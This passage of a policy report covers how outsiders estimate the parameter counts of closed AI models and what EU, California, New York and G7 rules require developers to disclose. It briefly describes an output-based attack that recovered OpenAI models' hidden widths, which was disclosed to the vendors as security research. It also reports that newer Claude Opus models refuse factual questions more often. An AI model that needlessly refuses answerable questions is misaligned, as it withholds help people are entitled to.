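In 2024, a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich used this to recover the widths of two older OpenAI models, Ada (1,024) and Babbage (2,048), for less than $20. The GPT-3 table lists these widths for models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so outsiders could use OpenAI's earlier disclosure to infer each model's probable size. The team also recovered the width of the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it. They warned the affected companies before publication, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder.

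A separate group at the University of Southern California estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096. A dense model of that width would typically have around 7 billion parameters, but that figure is unreliable if the model is a mixture of experts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 both have a width of 7,168, but K3 is four times as large.

A model's text alone can also give clues to its size. Nikolić (2026), *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measured how accurately models had memorized well-known texts, using fragments of different lengths. One method tests which of two models is larger, and the other estimates a model's minimum size by comparing its results with those of open-weight models. The methods correctly ordered closed models by size within a company's product range. The results also suggested that some developers have greatly enlarged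 their models between generations, while others have stayed under a size ceiling.

Shared mistakes can reveal whether two products have the same underlying model, because independently trained models almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. Li found that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions both got wrong, which suggests that they have the same weights and therefore the same size. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions both got wrong, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made after the main training. These results don't prove that the models are the same, because each pair was compared on so few questions.

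### Estimates from obscure facts

Li's main method turns the link between size and factual recall into a way of estimating size. Li drew a line through the scores of the 93 open-weight models and used it to convert each closed model's score into a number of parameters. In symbols,

N = 10^((A − β)/α),

where A is the share of answers that were correct, N is the total parameter count in billions, and α and β describe the line. The slope α is 0.159, so a model ten times as large scores about 16 percentage points higher.

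Five more points on the score double the estimated size. When DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned before answering, its score rose by 17.3 points, enough to raise its estimated size twelvefold, though its parameter count did not change.

To test the method, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of predictions were within a factor of three. Some were much worse. The method estimated about 490 billion parameters for an Nvidia model that has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

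These are some of Li's estimates for closed models, based on data up to June 2026:

| Model | Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 4.7T | 1.5T to 15.1T |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 3.5T | 1.1T to 11.2T |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 3.0T | 0.9T to 9.6T |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2.0T | 0.6T to 6.3T |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.1T | 0.3T to 3.4T |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.24T | 0.07T to 0.75T |

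The ranges overlap too much to establish which of the top four models is largest. They are also too narrow for the biggest models, because only two of the open models Li used had more than about a trillion parameters.

The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is almost certainly too low. Li's estimates for Opus models without reasoning fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the fall to the newer models refusing to answer more often, since the scoring treats refusals as errors. The estimates for such models are better read as minimums.

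Model families also differ in how well they store facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) independently found that recall rises with size across 16 dense models, but that Llama models consistently scored above the trend and Gemma and Qwen models below it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models fall above or below the trend.

The scoring rule affects the estimate as much as any of these factors. Li's first version of the paper subtracted points for wrong answers and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Outside researchers changed one detail of the scoring, removed ambiguous questions, and got about 1.5 trillion. Li has since dropped the penalty and cleaned up the questions, and now estimates 4.7 trillion. Several of these rules fit the open models, whose sizes are known, almost equally well, so researchers can't use those models to tell which rule is right for the others.

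Estimates from different methods are roughly compatible. GPT-4o scored 65.4% on Li's test, which corresponds to about 390 billion parameters on the same line, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 200 billion. Both could be right, because Epoch AI's estimate is based on serving speed, which mostly reflects active parameters, while Li's test measures factual recall, which reflects the total. GPT-4's score corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, and the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is just inside that estimate's 90% range.

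Remarks by rivals deserve more caution than any of these estimates. One such remark, made at Cursor's conference, was that a model with 1.5 trillion parameters matched Opus and GPT in size. Cursor had an interest in the comparison, and Li's range for GPT-5.5 only just includes 1.5 trillion.

### What estimation does to the arguments

If outsiders can already estimate that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters, withholding its size hides only the precise figure. Rivals can probably make better estimates than the public because they run similar hardware, know what it costs, and have unpublished models of their own to compare with. Secrecy about the total count therefore likely hides more from customers and independent researchers than from the competitors it is aimed at.

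A rival with a tenfold range still can't tell whether GPT-5.5 is about half the size of Kimi K3 or five times as large. The estimation methods also reveal almost nothing about the number of experts, the network's depth or the design of its attention layers. Estimation therefore weakens the case for withholding a total parameter count but hardly affects the case for withholding a detailed architecture.

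Secrecy also has drawbacks for the developer. A wrong figure can spread widely, as the 9.7-trillion-parameter estimate for GPT-5.5 did, and the company can't correct it without revealing what it wants to withhold. To make attacks on outputs harder, developers have limited features of their services, some of which researchers used for legitimate work.

The same error ranges are a good reason to disclose size. An estimate that could be three times too high or too low is too imprecise for deciding how much memory to buy, and it may not show whether a model exceeds a legal compute threshold. The one outside estimate of active parameters that could later be checked, for Kimi K3, was off by a factor of two, even though Moonshot had published the total parameter count and the number of experts.

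Estimation also depends on other developers' openness, because Li's line is based on models of known size. Kimi K3 was released too late for Li's study, but it gives researchers a much-needed point of comparison above a trillion parameters. Each large open model makes the size of closed models a little easier to estimate, so a company can't fully protect this information by withholding it.

### Ranges, delayed release and auditors

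A developer that won't publish an exact parameter count could publish a range, but to be useful the range has to be narrower than outsiders' own estimates. "More than a trillion parameters" would add almost nothing to Li's estimate for GPT-5.5, while "between 4 and 8 trillion" would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of ten to a factor of two without revealing the design. SpaceXAI's "1.5T-scale" label for its Grok models is close to this approach but gives no upper or lower bound.

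Developers could also publish a rounded total parameter count and give the active count only to regulators, who need it to check training compute. The total is less commercially sensitive because it reveals less about running costs, and it is the better guide to how much factual knowledge a model holds.

Delaying disclosure of a model's size protects the developer while the model is new. In August 2025, xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* gives its size as 268 billion total parameters, with eight experts. By then the figure was little use to customers choosing a current model, but researchers could still use it to study how models had grown or to test old estimates.

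A delay works only if the developer keeps to it. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, Elon Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, around February 2026. Li's study, with data up to June, still treats Grok 3 as a closed model of unknown size. A company would be easier to hold to a fixed date in its transparency report, such as one year after launch or the day it withdraws the model, than to a remark on social media.

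OpenAI could easily start by disclosing the size of the original GPT-4. Epoch AI noted that Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, already outperformed that model on benchmarks overall. Competitors would probably gain little from learning GPT-4's parameter count now.

Confidential disclosure suits the details most valuable to rivals. OpenAI stated in the GPT-4 report that it planned to share further technical details with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. EU law also provides for confidential filing with regulators. An auditor who sees the exact figures can check a compute claim or confirm that a published range is accurate, then announce the result without revealing them. But an auditor's assurance isn't enough for customers to plan their hardware or for researchers to study how ability changes with model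 size, so confidential disclosure works best alongside a public range.

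## What does the law require developers to disclose about size?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document a model's parameter count and architecture, and to share this information with companies that build on the model and with regulators that request it. It does not require public disclosure. California, New York and the G7 also have transparency rules, but these mainly concern safety practices and don't cover parameter counts.

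### Six policies compared in 2024

For their 2024 proposal, Bommasani and colleagues compared the Index's 100 questions with six government policies as they stood on 1 February 2024. Only the EU AI Act, then awaiting formal adoption, matched the questions on components, size and architecture.

| Policy | Type | Who receives the information | Matching questions | Components, size and architecture |
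|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mandatory | Public, companies, government | 30 | All three |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Mandatory, but only proposed | Public | 20 | None |
| G7 code of conduct | Voluntary | Public | 12 | None |
| Canada's code of conduct | Voluntary | Public, companies | 9 | None |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | Public | 7 | None |
| US executive order | Mandatory | Government | 5 | None |

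One annotator read each policy and counted a match only if the policy addressed the same issue as the question, directed the requirement at developers of foundation models, and explicitly called for transparency or information sharing. In doubtful cases the team tended not to count a match, because there was little evidence of how governments would interpret such new policies.

Each policy had only one annotator, so there is no measure of how often two annotators would have agreed. This matters little for size and architecture, because the AI Act names both. The match on components is less certain, because the Act's documentation lists refer to "the elements of the model" but have no separate entry for its parts. A second annotator might have judged that match differently.

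The table also doesn't show who receives each piece of information. The public appears in the EU row because the Act requires developers to publish some information, but this doesn't include model size.

The proposed US Act called for developers to disclose the amount of training data and the training compute, but not the parameter count. Readers could have used those two figures to estimate the active parameter count with the 6ND rule. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

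None of the six policies specified how precise a developer's figures had to be. The EU has since specified this for parameter counts in a standard form.

### The AI Act's two lists

The Act calls the developer of a general-purpose AI model its provider. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four main duties for providers. They have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, which is the only one of these that has to be public.

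*Annex XI* (2024) lists the minimum contents of the documentation for regulators, including "the architecture and number of parameters". The list applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the provider of a small model may be able to give less detail. That is a weak reason to leave out a parameter count, which takes almost no effort to produce. For models with systemic risk, the most capable group, a further part of the annex requires a detailed description of the system architecture where applicable, including how the software components fit together.

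The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what providers must tell companies that build on their models. It has the same phrase about architecture and parameters, without the qualification about size and risk. But Article 53 makes this duty subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information, so a provider has a legal argument for giving its customers less than it gives a regulator.

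Neither annex defines "number of parameters", so a provider could give either the total or the active count, and the provider of an image generator could leave out the text encoder.

### The exemption for open-source models

A provider doesn't have to prepare either set of documents if it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. This exemption does little to reduce disclosure of size, because anyone can count the parameters in the published weights.

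The exemption for open-weight models does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would therefore need full documentation even if its license were completely open.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines also rule out models that providers charge for and licenses that restrict use above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licenses require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so they would not qualify.

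### Parameter counts in the classification of models

The parameter count can also help to determine whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply at all. A European Commission question-and-answer page quotes one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding by themselves. According to this recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, should count as general enough. The recital doesn't specify which parts of a model to include in the count. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 1,067 million parameters with its text encoder and autoencoder, which is over a billion, but its denoising network alone has only 860 million.

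The Commission avoided this problem in its guidelines by using training compute instead. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission chose this threshold as roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the 6ND rule, that much data would be about 17 trillion tokens.

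Parameter counts have a smaller role in identifying systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The annex lists the number of parameters first, followed by training data, compute, modalities, test results and numbers of users. It sets no threshold for parameters and doesn't specify whether to use the total or the active count.

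### The Model Documentation Form

In July 2025, independent experts working with the Commission completed a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers comply. Rishi Bommasani, who also led the Index, was vice-chair of the working group that wrote its chapter on transparency. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form that lets providers record the required information in one place.

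Each entry in the *Model Documentation Form* has three boxes that show who may receive it. The recipients are the AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the national authorities of EU countries, and "downstream providers", the companies that build on the model:

| Recipient | Size | Architecture | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Total parameters, to at least two significant figures | General description, plus key design specifications | On request |
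| National authorities | One of eight size bands | General description, plus key design specifications | On request, through the AI Office |
| Downstream providers | One of eight size bands | General description | Without having to ask |
| Public | Nothing required | Nothing required | |

In the architecture entry, developers give "a general description", with a recommended length of 20 words. The form's example is "a transformer architecture", which would fit almost every leading language model. But 20 words are enough for an informative description. For example, DeepSeek could write, "Decoder-only mixture-of-experts transformer with 61 layers, 58 of which route each token to eight of 256 experts plus one shared."

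The entry on design specifications should describe the main design choices and the rationale and assumptions behind them, in a recommended 100 words. Downstream providers don't receive this entry, so they may learn nothing about the architecture except that it is a transformer.

For size, the AI Office gets a figure such as 7.3 × 10¹⁰, or 73 billion. Two significant figures limit the rounding error to about 5%, which is much stricter than the Index's single significant figure. The other recipients get only a band:

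| Band | Weights at 16 bits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500M | Up to 1 GB | AIST-87M |
| 500M to 5B | 1 to 10 GB | SDXL base model (3.5B) |
| 5B to 15B | 10 to 30 GB | Gemma 3 12B |
| 15B to 50B | 30 to 100 GB | The larger Granite 4 (30B) |
| 50B to 100B | 100 to 200 GB | HunyuanImage 3.0 (80B) |
| 100B to 500B | 200 GB to 1 TB | BLOOM (176B) |
| 500B to 1T | 1 to 2 TB | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) |
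| Over 1T | Over 2 TB | Kimi K3 (2.8T) |

Companies learn least from the bands about the largest models. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, which is entirely within the top band, so a company that received "over 1T" from OpenAI would learn nothing it couldn't get from Li's paper. A band would be more useful for Claude Opus 4.8, because Li's range of 70 to 750 billion parameters overlaps three bands.

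A downstream provider could object that a range doesn't meet Annex XII's requirement to disclose the "number of parameters". The model's provider could answer that the Act also protects trade secrets and that a range is a reasonable compromise. The EU's Court of Justice would have the final say. The practical harm is limited, because another entry specifies the hardware downstream providers need, and a company that uses a model through an online service doesn't have to load it into its own memory.

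### Active parameters and components

The form includes an entry for the computation needed to run the model on a stated task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, to two significant figures. Readers can use this figure to estimate the number of active parameters, which the form doesn't cover. DeepSeek-V3 performs about 74 billion operations per token, so its entry for 100,000 tokens would be about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Dividing that by 100,000 tokens and by two operations per parameter gives 37 billion, the model's active parameter count. For long texts, the estimate would be too high.

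Both the AI Office and the national authorities can request this entry. A national authority could therefore use it to estimate DeepSeek-V3's active count quite closely, while knowing only that the total is between 500 billion and a trillion. This is odd if the bands are meant to protect trade secrets, because the active count is more sensitive than the total.

National authorities would have much less success with the training figures because they receive training compute only to the nearest power of ten and the amount of data to one significant figure. The AI Office receives both to two significant figures, which is precise enough to check the active parameter count a second way.

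The form also doesn't ask for a count for each component. Black Forest Labs would report FLUX.2 [dev] in the 15 to 50 billion band if it left out the text encoder, and in the 50 to 100 billion band if it included it. A company comparing image generators by their bands could be misled if one developer counted the text encoder and another didn't.

Providers have to explain how they measured compute and energy use, but the form has no entry for how they counted parameters. Adding a line that states which parts and tables the total includes would fix this.

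The entry on model dependencies is more demanding. A provider that modified or fine-tuned an existing general-purpose model has to name that model and its version, and all three recipients may see the answer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If eWeek's account of Composer 2 is right, Cursor used about three times the original compute. A company in that position would have to name a base model such as Kimi K2.5 to regulators on request and to any companies building on its model, but not to ordinary users.

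### What stays confidential

Each regulator's request for information from the form must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the entries strictly necessary for the regulator's task at that time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also states that providers supply the documentation when the AI Office asks for it, so there is no central file to which providers automatically report parameter counts.

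Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities, and others involved in applying it, to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. An official who learned the exact size of GPT-5.5 could use it to check OpenAI's compute figure but could not publish the size. This meets most of the commercial objections to disclosure, but outside researchers still would not learn the size.

Providers may publish more, and Oliver and Bommasani's chapter encourages them to consider releasing some or all of the documented information. A provider that has filled in the form already has a parameter count, so the effort of producing one is no longer a reason to withhold it.

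### Who has signed the Code

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Five of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) scored zero on basic model properties in that year's Index. These five have therefore committed to keeping records for regulators of information they don't publish.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made no commitment to use the form. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as companies that had not signed by January 2026. The 180 or so organizations that appear in news reports from the summer of 2026 signed a different code, on labeling AI-generated content.

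A provider that doesn't sign the code of practice has the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies. Harmonised European standards would create that presumption for the duties they cover.

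### The position in December 2026

The documentation duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million. The Commission named documentation among the duties it would enforce, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

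The Commission's power to evaluate models gives it a way to check the size a provider reports. A 2026 European Union regulation on these evaluations notes that the Commission can request access to a model through technical means that include its source code. With a closed model's code and configuration, an evaluator could count the parameters instead of relying on the form.

The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It left Annexes XI, XII and XIII as they were, so the requirements on architecture and parameter counts did not change. The Commission can still amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops, without a new Act, unless Parliament or the Council objects. It could use this power to require developers to disclose active parameters or a breakdown by component.

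The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, such a request can cover the documentation that Article 53 requires and must give a deadline. 高 describes a complaint channel for companies that build on a model and consider its provider's technical documentation inadequate. A company that received no size band could use this channel.

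In September, a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was responding to incidents involving OpenAI's agents, not to missing documentation, so his remarks give little indication of how strictly the Commission will treat a vague entry for model size.

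Enforcement doesn't yet cover every model. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. These include flagship models from the 2025 Index, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The extra time doesn't apply to models released since 2 August 2025, such as GPT-5.5.

### California, New York and the G7

The best-known transparency rules outside the EU compare as follows:

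| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Size or architecture required | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Neither | Public; a state emergency office for some risk information |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Neither | Public; state authorities |
| G7 reporting framework | Voluntary, open since February 2025 | Neither | Public |

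California's law requires a "transparency report", but its contents differ from those Bommasani and colleagues proposed. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer could meet all these requirements without disclosing how many parameters its model has.

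Developers may redact parts of the published documents to protect trade secrets or security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This resembles the 2024 advice to keep a withheld entry in the report and explain why it was withheld. But it doesn't help readers learn a model's size, because the law doesn't require developers to disclose it, so they can omit it without redacting or explaining anything.

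New York's legislature passed a different bill in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It covers large developers' safety frameworks and requires the developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

Both states use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither law requires developers to publish the figures outsiders would need to check a model against it. The public therefore largely depends on developers to decide correctly whether the laws apply to them.

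The G7 framework builds on the voluntary code of conduct from the 2024 comparison. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the framework and publishes companies' answers online. Companies describe how they identify risks, secure their systems, govern themselves and label AI-generated content. They also report whether they publish documentation on what their systems can and can't do. The framework has no obvious place to give a parameter count because companies describe their practices as a whole rather than a single model, but a company could still link to a separate transparency report for each model.
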